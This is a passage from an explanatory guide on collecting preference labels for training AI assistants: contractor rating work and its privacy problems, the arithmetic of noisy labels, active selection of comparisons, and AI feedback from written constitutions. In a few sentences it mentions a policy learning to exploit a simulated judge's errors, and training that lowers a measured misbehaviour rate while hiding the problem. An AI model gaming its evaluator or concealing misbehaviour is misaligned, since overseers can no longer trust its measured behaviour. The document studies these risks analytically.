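Two reports for the news site 404 Media describe this work in unusual detail. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) covers hundreds of contractors who read real ChatGPT conversations for OpenAI. They read the user's prompt, summarise what they think the user wants, then rate and critique a set of replies. One guide describes the desired style as "clear, natural and appropriately warm", which is about as vague as the furniture manager's rule. Other documents show contractors training ChatGPT to flatter users less and to stop presenting itself as human.

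Project Lily is one of several OpenAI projects. According to an internal document cited by Cox (2026) in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, these projects can include more than ten thousand contractors. Contractors are not allowed to use AI for the work, and two told Cox that people had lost their jobs for doing so. One said it happened "all the time". Mercor, which had employed two of Cox's sources, said that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it catches. These accounts come from a few anonymous workers and leaked documents, so we cannot tell from them how common the practice is.

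Cheating is hard to detect. The contractors who review other people's work are told not to use AI detection software, because it is unreliable. They look for repetitive wording, typical AI punctuation and suspiciously fast work. Cheating on comparisons is even harder to detect, because the worker only clicks on an answer and there is no writing to examine. The firm would have to rely on timing and on hidden check pairs that the manager has already judged.

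A fourth contractor, who had worked on models for various companies, admitted to Cox that they chose replies at random or deliberately picked the worst one. They felt guilty about the work and wanted to sabotage the training, but doubted that their sabotage made much difference among hundreds of other raters.

The conversations raise a privacy problem. Contractors in Project Lily do not see usernames, but they sometimes see a summary of the user's past requests and where the user may live. OpenAI told Cox that a model called Privacy Filter first removes personal information, but the company acknowledges that the model can miss some. Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, reports that when 404 Media asked OpenAI where it tells users about human readers, the company pointed to a help page only after publication. Anthropic confirmed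 that it also uses human review for users who switch on a setting that allows it, and said it removes account identifiers first.

The legal position is unsettled. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case between two EU bodies, that an organisation must inform people when it collects their data, even if the eventual recipient cannot identify them. Constantin argues that OpenAI therefore had a duty to inform users when it collected their chats. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* covers a proposed class action by two ChatGPT users who accuse OpenAI of misleading them about privacy.

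Meta has the same problem as OpenAI. *AI Contractors at Meta Could See Users’ Personal Data, Including Selfies* (Shibu, 2025) describes contractors who saw phone numbers and email addresses in chats with Meta's assistant. Meta told Fortune (2025) that it limits what contractors see, but that those on personalisation projects can see some personal information.

The furniture firm should tell customers that people may read their complaints, and should remove names, addresses and payment details before any outsider sees the complaints. Someone should then read a sample, because a widow's letter about cancelling a bed can identify her to a neighbour even without her name.

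### How much a noisy label is worth

Even honest, careful labellers often disagree. The people who labelled InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Researchers on the earlier summarisation project agreed with each other at the same rate, so carelessness is probably not the main cause of the disagreement.

Agreement is not the same as accuracy. Suppose that each pair has a better reply, and that every labeller picks it with probability p, making mistakes independently of the others. Two labellers agree when both are right or both are wrong:

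agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Setting this to 0.73 gives p = 0.84, so each labeller is right 84% of the time. They agree less often than that because either of them can make a mistake.

The amount that one label teaches can be measured in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers were equally likely. A label that is always right carries 1 bit, and a coin toss carries none. In between, the formula is:

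information = 1 + p · log₂(p) + (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

At 84% accuracy, a binary label carries 0.36 bits of information, nearly two thirds less than the 1 bit an error-free label carries.

Suppose the firm can afford three labels. If three people judge the same pair and the majority wins, the verdict is right 93% of the time and carries 0.64 bits. If each person judges a different pair, each verdict is right only 84% of the time, but the three together carry 1.09 bits. Recording whether the vote on the shared pair was 3–0 or 2–1 raises its value to 0.71 bits, still well below 1.09. For training, the firm should spread its labels over as many different pairs as it can, because the reward model learns from all the pairs at once and averages out the mistakes.

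Test sets are different because the firm wants to know the score itself. A perfect model would score only 84% against single labels, but 93% against the majority of three labels. Repeated labels also let the manager study the model's individual mistakes without wondering whether the label was wrong. If the firm only wanted to know which of two models was better, single labels on three times as many pairs would be more sensitive, provided the firm had enough real complaints.

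The same arithmetic applies to sabotage. If one labeller in twenty deliberately chose the worse reply, and the firm could not tell who, the average label would lose about a fifth of its information. A single saboteur among hundreds of labellers would do almost no harm.

### Where the calculation fails

Labellers often make the same mistakes. Suppose a confident falsehood fools everyone on 20% of pairs. Two labellers could still agree 73% of the time overall, but each would be right only 63% of the time. Asking more people would not help with those pairs, because they would be fooled too.

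In some pairs, neither reply is better. If 46% of pairs were obvious and the other 54% were toss-ups, agreement would again be 73%, although nobody had made a mistake. The firm can tell this case from the previous one only by having some pairs judged several times and looking at where the disagreements fall, or by checking labels against the manager's considered choices.

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) addresses another assumption, that all labellers are equally good. Standard training treats a 3–2 vote the same as a 5–0 vote. Under the simple model above, the majority in a 5–0 vote is almost certainly right, while the majority in a 3–2 vote is right 84% of the time, no better than one person's label.

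Their method estimates the true preferences and the labellers' reliability together. For each labeller, it keeps a table of how often that person answers A, B or "tie" for each possible true answer. It uses the tables to estimate the true answers, uses those answers to correct the tables, and repeats until both settle. The tables capture consistent errors as well as carelessness, so if a labeller reliably picks the worse reply, the method treats their vote for A as evidence for B.

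The method then weights each pair in training by how much the reliable labellers agree. Among equally reliable labellers, the agreement score is 1 for a 5–0 vote, 0.28 for 4–1 and 0.03 for 3–2. Another formula compresses these scores so that even an evenly split pair keeps more than half the weight of a unanimous one. Huang and colleagues report that the method outperformed standard ones on benchmarks.

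The method assumes that each pair has one true preference. The researchers describe this as a statistical device and do not insist on a single correct answer. But if a third of labellers consistently prefer brisk replies and the rest prefer chatty ones, the method would tend to mark that third as unreliable. The furniture firm can accept this because it has chosen whose taste to follow, but a company serving the public would be treating a minority's taste as error.

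### Whether more comparisons keep helping

In the early summarisation work, extra comparisons improved the reward model only slightly. *Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) studied the whole process and found that more comparisons, and more varied ones, improved the reward model, but only part of that improvement carried over to the policy. Larger reward models brought modest gains, and larger policies benefited less from RLHF when the reward model stayed the same. Extra computing produced less improvement in RLHF than in pretraining.

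In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models with up to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million preferences from public forums. The models kept getting better at spotting deceptive answers as the data grew, and the larger ones also improved on questions with definite answers. The researchers found no trend with scale on subjective preferences. Their subjective tests relied on the choices of a limited number of people or AI judges, whose tastes may differ from those of a forum. This result is discouraging for anyone hoping to learn one manager's taste from millions of strangers, but it offers little evidence on whether collecting more of her own choices would help.

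A theoretical result supports keeping the manager involved. In *Labels or Preferences?*, Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026) study how to divide a fixed budget between expensive true labels and cheap comparisons when estimating a statistical quantity, such as how strongly hedging goes with politeness in online requests. They prove that without some true labels, the estimate may not approach the right answer however much other data there is. Comparisons are worth adding when they provide enough information for their price. Training an assistant is a different problem, but the manager's careful choices are much like the true labels, and outsiders' choices are the cheaper substitute.

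### A budget for the complaints assistant

Suppose the manager can spare about 50 more hours, and her time costs the firm $60 an hour. Outside labellers earn the median $50 an hour, and the platform adds 30%, so they cost the firm $65 an hour. Everyone takes two minutes per comparison. All these numbers except the $50 are invented.

| Work on refund replies | Who | Comparisons | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
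| Trial on 100 pairs the manager has judged | Three outsiders | 300 | 10 | $650 |
| Training pairs, one label each | Outsiders | 3,000 | 100 | $6,500 |
| Hidden check pairs | Outsiders | 150 | 5 | $325 |
| Training pairs, one label each | Manager | 600 | 20 | $1,200 |
| Test set of 300 pairs, judged two or three times | Manager | 645 | 21.5 | $1,290 |
| Fresh pairs after the first round of training | Outsiders | 1,200 | 40 | $2,600 |
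| Fresh test pairs from the new assistant | Manager | 300 | 10 | $600 |
| Total | | 6,195 | 206.5 | $13,165 |

For the test set, the manager judges every pair twice, a week apart, and looks a third time at the 45 or so where she changed her mind. If she gives the same verdict both times for 85% of pairs, as in the earlier example, and her mistakes are random, about 98% of the final verdicts will match her settled view.

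The trial comes first because the rest of the budget depends on it. If outsiders match her settled choices 84% of the time, each of their labels carries 0.36 bits about her taste, against 0.59 for one of her own. Their 3,000 labels would be worth about 1,840 of hers, or 61 hours of her time. Buying them for $6,500 makes sense only if an hour of her time is worth more than about $106 to the firm. It might well be if customers are waiting, but her salary alone would not justify the purchase.

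If the outsiders match her only 65% of the time, each of their labels carries 0.07 bits of information, and it takes nine of them to equal one of hers. The firm should then improve the instructions and try again, or use only her labels. With 100 trial pairs, each person's measured match rate could be off by 7 points either way, so a measured rate of 80% would not be a reason to dismiss anyone.

The firm should buy the 3,000 training labels in stages, starting with 1,000. With a test set of 300 pairs, it will rarely detect a gain smaller than about 4 points, so the differences it saw by checking after every few hundred labels would be mostly noise. It would do better to train once on a quarter of the data and once on all of it. If the larger set brings no visible improvement, the money for the next batch is better spent on different refund cases or more of the manager's time.

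## Choosing which comparisons to ask for

The furniture firm can pay outsiders to label 3,000 refund comparisons, but it still has to decide which replies they will compare. The simplest plan is to have the assistant write two replies to each complaint and ask about every pair. Many of those labels would do little to improve the reward model. Sometimes both replies apologise and promise the money within five days, so they differ only in wording. Sometimes one reply ignores the complaint, and the reward model already gives the other a 95% chance of winning. If that prediction is sound, the label carries at most 0.29 bits of information, compared with up to 1 bit when the reward model cannot predict the outcome at all. And if the firm generates all the pairs at the start, some of the later labels will concern faults that the assistant no longer has.

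In online collection, developers ask people to compare replies that the current policy has just written. They can also use active learning, where they estimate which pairs of replies the reward model is uncertain about and ask people to compare those.

### Keeping up with the model

In offline collection, all the labels concern the starting model's replies. The Pong agent that learned only from early comparisons showed what can go wrong with this. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) explains why online collection does better. If the starting assistant rarely writes a good refund reply, most pairs compare two poor ones, and the labels provide little information about what makes a reply good. After a round of training, good replies are more common, so the next batch of comparisons is more informative, and the cycle repeats.

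For a simplified kind of policy, the number of comparisons needed to get within a distance ε of the ideal policy provably grows in proportion to ln(1/ε) online. Offline, it grows in proportion to 1/ε² in the worst case. Cutting ε from 0.1 to 0.01 would therefore take twice as many comparisons online and, in the worst case, 100 times as many offline. The proof assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly and that each batch is large enough.

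Offline labels look better if the only goal is to identify the best reply. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) proves that the number of labels needed for this grows only with log(1/ε), even offline, where ε is the average loss from picking the wrong reply. But the proof assumes that the best reply to every prompt beats all the others by some minimum margin. This seems unlikely for complaints, where two excellent replies may differ by one adjective.

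Online collection is also limited to replies the model generates, as the survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) points out. If the assistant never offers a partial refund with a replacement part, no labeller can prefer that reply until someone writes a demonstration of it.

### How Google DeepMind's method picks a pair

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, combined both remedies at Google DeepMind. Their method repeats four steps:

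1. The current policy writes 16 replies to each of 64 prompts, which gives 120 possible pairs per prompt.
2. A reward model scores every reply. Besides its usual score, it has 100 small add-on networks that each produce a score of their own.
3. For each pair, the add-ons give 100 predictions of the chance that the first reply wins. The algorithm picks the pair whose predictions vary most, and a judge chooses between the two replies.
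4. After 64 choices, the algorithm updates the reward model, the add-ons and the policy, then moves on to new prompts.

The add-ons share one large language model, so together they add less than 5% to its parameters. Each one combines a network whose random weights never change with a second network that learns from the comparisons. The random weights make the 100 predictions differ at first. Training brings the predictions together on replies like those the judge has seen, but they still vary widely on other replies. The researchers call this an epistemic neural network because it represents uncertainty that comes from a lack of knowledge. Some of the same researchers chose questions in a similar way in an earlier paper, *Exploration at Scale using Epistemic Neural Networks* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024), but they trained only the reward model and left the language model fixed.

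The selection rule is easier to follow with four networks instead of 100. Suppose they make these predictions about two pairs:

| | Predicted chance that the first reply wins | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Pair 2 | 0.1, 0.9, 0.2, 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.125 |

The variance is the average squared distance from the mean. For pair 2 the squared distances are 0.16, 0.16, 0.09 and 0.09, which average 0.125. An ordinary reward model might output 50% for both pairs, which would hide the difference. All four networks give about 50% for pair 1, so neither answer would be evidence for one network over another, whereas either answer on pair 2 would be strong evidence against two of them.

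One of the paper's examples asks whether a comment about getting water from vegetables is positive or negative. Before any training, the pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the highest was "positive" and "Neutral." Asking a labeller to compare the second pair is more useful.

Updating the policy this often is risky, because in earlier online methods performance rose for a while and then collapsed. Developers could go back to an earlier version or train more slowly, but either way they lost some of the improvement. Asghari and colleagues instead changed the signal that tells the policy how much more or less likely to make a reply:

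signal = P(this reply beats the other) − 0.5 + ε

Without the last term, a reply with a 70% chance of winning gets +0.2 and its rival gets −0.2. If ε is 0.01 (an invented value), they get +0.21 and −0.19. This small positive term, which the researchers call an affirmative nudge, prevented the collapse in their experiments, probably because making one reply less probable shifts probability to other replies, including bad ones that nobody has sampled. The nudge slightly favours replies the policy already writes.

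### A tenfold saving with a simulated human

Asghari and colleagues compared the full method with three others. The offline version collected every comparison on the starting model's replies. The periodic version switched to fresh replies after every 25,600 choices and retrained from scratch. The plain online version updated after every 64 choices, like the full method, but picked the two replies to compare at random from the 16. The researchers then measured how often each trained policy beat the starting model on 1,000 new prompts.

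With fewer than 20,000 choices, the full method matched what the offline version achieved with 200,000. The periodic and plain online versions fell in between. According to the paper, earlier work on active selection had reported savings of two to five times.

Choosing better comparisons accounts for only part of the tenfold gain. The offline version trained its policy on random pairs of replies. The plain online and full methods also trained on the highest- and lowest-scoring of the 16 replies, and both used the nudge, so the gap between them better measures what choosing the pairs adds. That gap is smaller than tenfold.

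The experiment replaced human raters with a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. This model scored both replies, turned the scores into a probability with the Bradley–Terry formula, and used that probability to draw a choice at random. Its answers were noisy, but they were unaffected by fatigue and reflected a single fixed set of preferences, and its mistakes followed exactly the formula that the learner assumed. The same model also judged the final test, so a policy that had learned to exploit its errors would have scored well. The simulator was chosen to be much larger than the policy, which had 9 billion parameters, so that its preferences would be more complex than anything the policy could represent. That was a sensible precaution, but it does not show how well the method works with inconsistent people.

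Some evidence suggests that gains like this can disappear with real judges. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) tested active selection on simulated control tasks, mostly with computed preferences. With labels from a crowd of real people, none of the active methods beat the same method choosing comparisons at random. Those tasks are very different from writing replies, and none of the methods learned the crowd's preferences well, so the result is a reason for caution but doesn't rule out gains from active selection with real judges.

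### Where the thousandfold figure comes from

The paper also projects that a million labels collected this way would match a billion collected offline. To get this figure, the researchers fitted a curve to each method's win rate w after n labels:

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 · (n/a)^−b

Here a is the number of labels at which the curve gives a 50% win rate, and b controls how quickly the remaining losses shrink. Write E for the efficient method and O for the offline one. They have the same win rate when:

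(n_E / a_E)^−b_E = (n_O / a_O)^−b_O

Solving for the number of offline labels gives n_O = a_O · (n_E / a_E)^ρ, where ρ is the ratio of the exponents, b_E / b_O. The gain is the number of offline labels divided by the number of efficient ones:

gain = n_O / n_E = constant × n_E^(ρ − 1)

Going from 20,000 labels to a million multiplies n_E by 50. For the gain to rise from 10 to 1,000 over that range, 50^(ρ − 1) must equal 100, which makes ρ about 2.2. The projection is very sensitive to this ratio. If ρ were 1.8, the gain at a million labels would be about 230. If both curves had the same exponent, the gain would stay at 10.

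The tenfold figure deserves far more weight than the projection. The experiment had 200,000 training prompts, with one choice for each, so a billion offline labels is 5,000 times more than the data covers. The projection also assumes that both methods keep improving towards a 100% win rate. The true gain would be larger than projected if the offline method levelled off first, because no number of offline labels would then catch up, and smaller if the efficient method did. The Salt's *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, a newsletter review, also accepts the improvement within the simulator but urges caution about the projection.

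### Uncertain pairs or lopsided pairs

The most uncertain pair is not always the best one to train on. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, compared many selection rules. For each prompt they collected replies from 30 open-weight models and used an ensemble, a group of networks like DeepMind's add-ons, to predict each reply's quality and how uncertain that prediction was. A rule then picked two replies, and a judge model labelled them. The researchers used the finished datasets in two ways, to fine-tune a policy directly with DPO and to train a reward model. These are the gains over the starting model in benchmark scores, which run from 0 to 1:

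| Rule for choosing the pair | Fine-tuned policy | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Most uncertain outcome | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Two replies that are both likely to be best | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| One reply likely to be best, one likely to be worst | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| A 32-billion-parameter model's reply against a 0.6-billion-parameter model's | 0.137 | 0.100 |

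For fine-tuning, asking about the most uncertain pairs did worse than choosing pairs at random. The best rules that used labels selected pairs with a wide gap in quality, and 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen this way produced better policies than 60,000 random ones. The reduction in data was smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 pairs to match the full dataset.

The last row is a problem for anyone trying to teach hard-to-state behaviour. That rule used no judgements and assumed that the larger model's reply was better, yet it produced the best fine-tuned policy. Although it did badly as a source of data for reward models and with two other training algorithms, its success suggests that the fine-tuning benchmarks, which cover mathematics, following instructions, truthfulness and general chat, mostly measure overall competence. The furniture manager's taste is more particular, and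 a larger model doesn't necessarily share it.

These results seem to contradict DeepMind's, but the two projects used their pairs differently. Melikidze and colleagues trained the policy on the same pairs that the judge had labelled, so each pair had to show clearly which kind of reply was better. In DeepMind's method, the uncertain pairs trained the reward model, and the policy then learned largely from the highest- and lowest-scoring replies. This difference may mean that a team with a separate reward model should ask for comparisons of uncertain pairs, while a team using DPO should prefer lopsided ones. The table gives this idea only weak support, because the reward model's gain from uncertain pairs over random ones (0.019) falls just short of the 0.02 that the researchers treat as significant.

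Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, instead focus on uncertainty about which reply wins, because their goal is to predict the winner of every pair correctly. Suppose the reward model's estimate of the gap between two replies ranges from 0.5 to 3.5. The first reply wins anywhere in that range, so another label is unnecessary. A second pair's range, from −0.3 to 0.4, is much narrower but includes zero, so the winner is still in doubt. Their rule picks the pair whose range would have to shrink most before it excluded zero.

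They prove that this can save many labels. In one example, there are d unrelated kinds of pair. One is a near-tie with a gap of ε, and the rest have a gap of 1. A standard rule that narrows every range equally needs labels in proportion to d/ε², while theirs needs them in proportion to d + 1/ε². With d = 100 and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 labels against 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

But nearly all the labels beyond the first few go to the near-tie, and a firm may not want to buy them. A gap of 0.1 means that people choose the better reply 52.5% of the time, so it takes around 1,500 labels to be reasonably sure which reply is better. The firm would have spent $3,250 to learn that two refund replies are almost equally good. Zhao and Jun acknowledge that it is an open question how a better reward model affects the final policy.

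Choosing comparisons carefully does not always help. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, trained policies of up to 7 billion parameters with DPO on fresh replies from the current policy, using AI judges. They selected the prompts with the most unpredictable replies, then the pairs with the largest predicted gap. This brought no consistent improvement over random pairs of equally fresh replies, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. Selection did help with one fragile model, Gemma-2B, which sometimes lost much of its general ability when trained on random pairs. They suggest that fresh replies are already so informative that selection has little to add, which is plausible, though they tested only one selection rule.

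*Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) also reports that two earlier active methods often did worse than random selection with the same number of labels. The paper's own method treats each objective, such as helpfulness or harmlessness, as a separate question about a pair, and selects the questions where the policy's current preference probably differs from the answer. It beat random selection on average reward in all nine combinations of model and dataset, but often only slightly, for example by 80.01 to 79.69.

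Overall, the case for fresh replies is stronger than the case for any particular way of choosing among them.

### When people disagree about the uncertain pairs

One objection to active learning is that the pairs that are hard for a model to predict may be the ones on which people disagree. The firm would then be paying for labels that don't establish which response is better.

Such pairs are common. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that labellers disagreed on 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in another, even excluding cases where they had only slight preferences. Length played a part in around 40% of the disagreements examined. For example, two replies to a question about whether gold or silver makes a better gift were 356 and 53 words long. Factual and other errors played a part in 14% of disagreements in the first dataset and 24% in the second. Ordinary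 reward models predicted a winner almost as decisively on these contested pairs as on pairs where everyone agreed, so a single score is a poor guide to whether labellers would disagree.

With an ensemble, developers can try to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. Inoshita and Ueno (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP*, use a standard formula for this:

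lack of data = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the separate predictions

Entropy measures how unpredictable an answer is, in bits. It is 1 for a 50% prediction and 0 for a certain one. Both pairs in the earlier example have an average prediction of 50%, so their total uncertainty is 1 bit. For pair 1, each network's prediction also has an entropy of 1 bit, so none of the uncertainty comes from lack of data. For pair 2, the networks' entropies average 0.60 bits, so the remaining 0.40 bits come from lack of data. *Beyond Labels* (2026) gives a simple example of the kind of uncertainty in pair 1, which is asking people whether the word "table" is positive or negative. Their answers would vary, but collecting more of them would teach the model nothing.

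DeepMind's variance rule therefore favours contested pairs until the networks have learned that they are contested, and then avoids them. Suppose the firm has 25 labels on each of two kinds of refund pair. On one kind the labellers pick the same side 95% of the time, and on the other they split evenly. The variance left in an estimated probability p is roughly p(1 − p)/25, which is 0.0019 for the first kind and 0.01 for the second. The rule would score the contested kind about five times as high, although the firm has equally many labels on both. The formula in bits gives about 0.03 for each, so it is the safer choice where disagreement is common.

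Neither measure is reliable enough to use unchecked. Inoshita and Ueno compared their model's estimates of ambiguity with how often people had disagreed about each of 23 emotions in Reddit comments. The correlation was 0.49 for their method and 0.29 for an ordinary ensemble. The lack-of-data measure failed when they used it to choose which comments to label, because a few emotions were common in the dataset and many were rare. Zhang and colleagues had more success by training on every labeller's answer instead of the majority's, and by having the reward model output a range of scores for each reply. This raised the AUC for detecting contested pairs by 0.16.

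The firm can check this by repeating the two managers' consistency test on 50 of the most uncertain pairs. If the first manager makes the same choices again and the second manager agrees with them, the reward model lacks data, and more labels for such pairs are worth buying. Otherwise, more labels are unlikely to help.

Training on a few more labels gives a second check. The networks' predictions should converge near 0 or 1 if the networks lacked data, and near 0.5 if the labellers are split. For pairs that settle near 0.5, *JUCAL* (2026) suggests collecting more information about each case, such as the customer's order history, instead of more labels.

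### Choosing pairs for the refund replies

For the furniture firm, the full DeepMind method is probably not worth building. The 3,000 outside labels cost $6,500, so halving the number would save only $3,250, which pays for 54 hours at the manager's rate. The method also needs an update after every 64 comparisons. At two minutes per comparison, one person would need just over two hours for each batch, and 3,000 labels would take 47 batches. A company buying 200,000 labels at the same price would spend about $433,000, and cutting that tenfold would easily pay for the engineers.

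The firm can still get part of the benefit cheaply. Since it is buying its labels in stages of 1,000, it can retrain the assistant between stages, so that each stage compares replies from the latest version. The assistant can write several replies to each complaint, and someone can discard the pairs in which both replies say the same thing. The firm should also spread the questions across different kinds of refund. As *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026) notes, scoring each question separately misses the overlap between them, so a list of the most uncertain pairs may contain many versions of the same question.

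If the firm wants to try active selection, it can choose 500 of the second thousand pairs by ensemble uncertainty and 500 at random, then train one reward model on each half. The 300 test pairs must be a random sample of refund cases. A test set of the hardest pairs would understate accuracy on ordinary complaints, and measured accuracy would fall further each time the selection rule got better at finding hard pairs. If the difference between the two models is too small to show up on 300 pairs, it wouldn't justify the extra engineering.

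## Letting a model do most of the judging

Even if the furniture firm chooses its refund comparisons well, a person still has to make each one. A judge model can compare thousands of replies in an afternoon at little cost. Developers call it AI feedback when they train on a model's comparisons or scores instead of a person's. The manager could write principles for the judge model to apply, or the firm could train it on a sample of her choices. She could also let it judge the easy pairs and send only the doubtful ones to people.

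### Judging from written principles

Anthropic introduced the best-known version in 2022, when Bai, Kadavath and colleagues published *Constitutional AI*. They wanted to train a harmless assistant without paying people to label harmful replies, so they wrote a short list of principles, which they called a constitution, and had a model apply it. TDWI's *Constitutional AI* (2026) describes the steps:

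1. The model answers a prompt, then criticises its own answer against the principles. It might ask whether the answer is honest, or whether it assists with something harmful.
2. It rewrites the answer to deal with the criticism, sometimes several times. Developers fine-tune the model on the final versions.
3. The fine-tuned model writes two replies to each new prompt, and a separate model picks the one that fits the principles better.
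4. Developers train the policy by reinforcement learning, using these picks instead of human comparisons.

The furniture assistant might first write "We are so terribly sorry for this awful experience". It would then check that sentence against the manager's principle about not grovelling and replace it with one plain apology. Bai and colleagues used 16 principles for the comparisons and drew one at random for each pair. They kept human comparisons for helpfulness, so AI feedback replaced only part of the labelling.

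In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, first published in 2023, Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google trained one policy on human comparisons and another on comparisons made by a language model, then asked people to assess the outputs. For summaries, people preferred the AI-feedback policy to the starting model 71% of the time, and the human-feedback policy 73% of the time. For helpful conversation, the figures were 63% and 64%. In a test of harmlessness, people judged 88% of the AI-feedback policy's replies harmless, compared with 76% for the human-feedback policy and 64% for the starting model.

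These experiments still relied on human judgement, but at an earlier stage. Someone chose the principles or wrote the judge model's instructions. The judge model learned what words like "honest" and "harmful" mean from a vast amount of human writing, and often from earlier human labels. But little has been written about what one particular manager means by "warm". For disputed refunds, her written criteria captured only half of what a model could learn from her choices, so a judge model that applies those criteria starts out missing the other half.

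The principles can be short. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes a later experiment in which the Constitutional AI team replaced the detailed list with a single general principle, roughly that the model should do what is good for humanity. The resulting model was better than an RLHF model at detecting harmfulness. Presumably this works because the judge model's earlier training fills in the details. The furniture firm could write "do what is best for the customer", but it would probably get average customer service, including the stock phrases the manager dislikes.

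### Principles that come with reasons

In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of standalone principles with a constitution that explains why its Claude models should act in certain ways, though it kept firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. According to Anthropic's announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, Claude uses the document to produce training data, including rankings of possible replies. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) quotes the reasoning behind the change, which is that clear rules are predictable and easy to check but can go wrong in unforeseen situations, whereas judgement can adapt and weigh competing considerations.

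Suppose the manager's principle is "apologise only once". A judge model might mark down a reply that apologises again when a customer reports a second, unrelated fault. If the manager adds "because repeating an apology for the same problem sounds like stalling", the judge model can infer that the new fault deserves its own apology.

Some recent experiments suggest that giving a model reasons for a behaviour changes what it learns. In one from Anthropic's fellows programme, researchers trained two models on documents about how they should behave, then fine-tuned both on the same examples of preferences about cheese. One model's documents had explained those preferences by a concern for affordability, and the other's by a liking for American things. Each model generalised towards the value given in its own documents. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn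 why* reports that models trained this way kept to their intended values significantly better, even in situations absent from the training.

Anthropic reaches a similar conclusion on its Alignment Science Blog. Some of its training reduced the measured rate of one kind of misbehaviour but didn't improve results on separate automated audits. The company considers such training risky because it makes problems harder to detect without removing them. Its best results came from teaching Claude to explain why some actions were better than others, or from giving it richer descriptions of how it should be. Fictional stories about AIs behaving admirably also helped, although they were very different from the tests.

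This evidence comes from the company whose approach it supports, and it concerns broad values. It doesn't show that a judge model predicts one person's taste better when given that person's reasons. The firm can easily test this by giving the judge model the manager's principles with and without reasons, then comparing how often each version agrees with her choices on pairs she has already judged.

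Reasons can also resolve ambiguity in the comparisons. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) points out that a single choice may fit several unrelated or even conflicting principles. If the manager prefers a short reply that gives the date of the refund, a model trying to infer her principle could reasonably propose brevity or precision. A sentence from her explaining the choice would help, but people are often wrong about their own reasons, so the firm should test the principle on other pairs before relying on it.

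Principles also change, and retraining a model for each new version is slow. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) proposes training a model to reason about whatever principles it receives. Each training prompt comes with a constitution drawn at random from a large pool of principles gathered from people, so the model cannot succeed by memorising one set. Developers can then supply a new constitution in ordinary language when they use the model. If this works well enough, the firm could change its refund policy and have the judge model apply the new one the same day.

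### Training a small labeller on some of the human comparisons

If the manager can't put her taste into principles, a model can learn it from her choices and then label more pairs for her. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, tested how small that model could be. They used 30% of the human labels in public comparison datasets to train a labeller with 125 million or 500 million parameters, in the same way as a reward model. The labeller then chose between the replies in the other 70% of pairs, and they used its choices to train much larger policies, with up to 14 billion parameters.

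They also gave each pair a weight that depended on the labeller's confidence:

weight = 2 × (P − 0.5)

Here P is the probability that the labeller gives to the reply it chose. A choice made with 95% confidence gets a weight of 0.9, and one made with 55% confidence gets 0.1, so the confident choice counts nine times as much in training.

Afzali and colleagues measured how often each trained policy's replies scored higher than its starting model's. For a 7-billion-parameter policy, the average over four datasets was 70.6% with the small labeller and 65.1% with DPO on all the human labels. For a 1.3-billion-parameter policy, the figures were 68.8% and 66.4%. They also report that the method beat full human labelling with 20% of the human labels. The difference was 70.3% against 69.7% in a single run, which is too close to count as a win.

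It seems odd that this worked, because the labeller matched the human labels only 63% to 69% of the time. One likely explanation is that its confident choices were mostly on pairs with an obvious difference. Obvious and marginal pairs count equally in human labels, and labellers make more mistakes on marginal ones. This fits the earlier finding that DPO learns best from lopsided pairs.

The comparison was probably less fair than it looks. A reward model scored the replies, and no people checked them. The policies also had different starting models, because the researchers first fine-tuned each one on the replies its labeller preferred. If the small labeller produced a worse starting model, that model would have been easier for its policy to beat. A better test would have people compare the finished policies directly.

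In one dataset, the 20% labelled by humans came to 34,000 comparisons, over 50 times the 600 training comparisons the furniture firm's manager plans to make. With only a few hundred, the firm would probably do better to show some of them to a large judge model than to train a small judge.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) offers some support for that plan. It tested several ways of labelling pairs by how often they agreed with a trusted set of human labels. A language model agreed more often with human guidance than without it. Retrieving suitable examples for each new pair raised agreement further, above that of people working without a model. For a complaint about a scratched table, the firm could show the judge model the manager's verdicts on five similar complaints.

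### Sending only the doubtful cases to people

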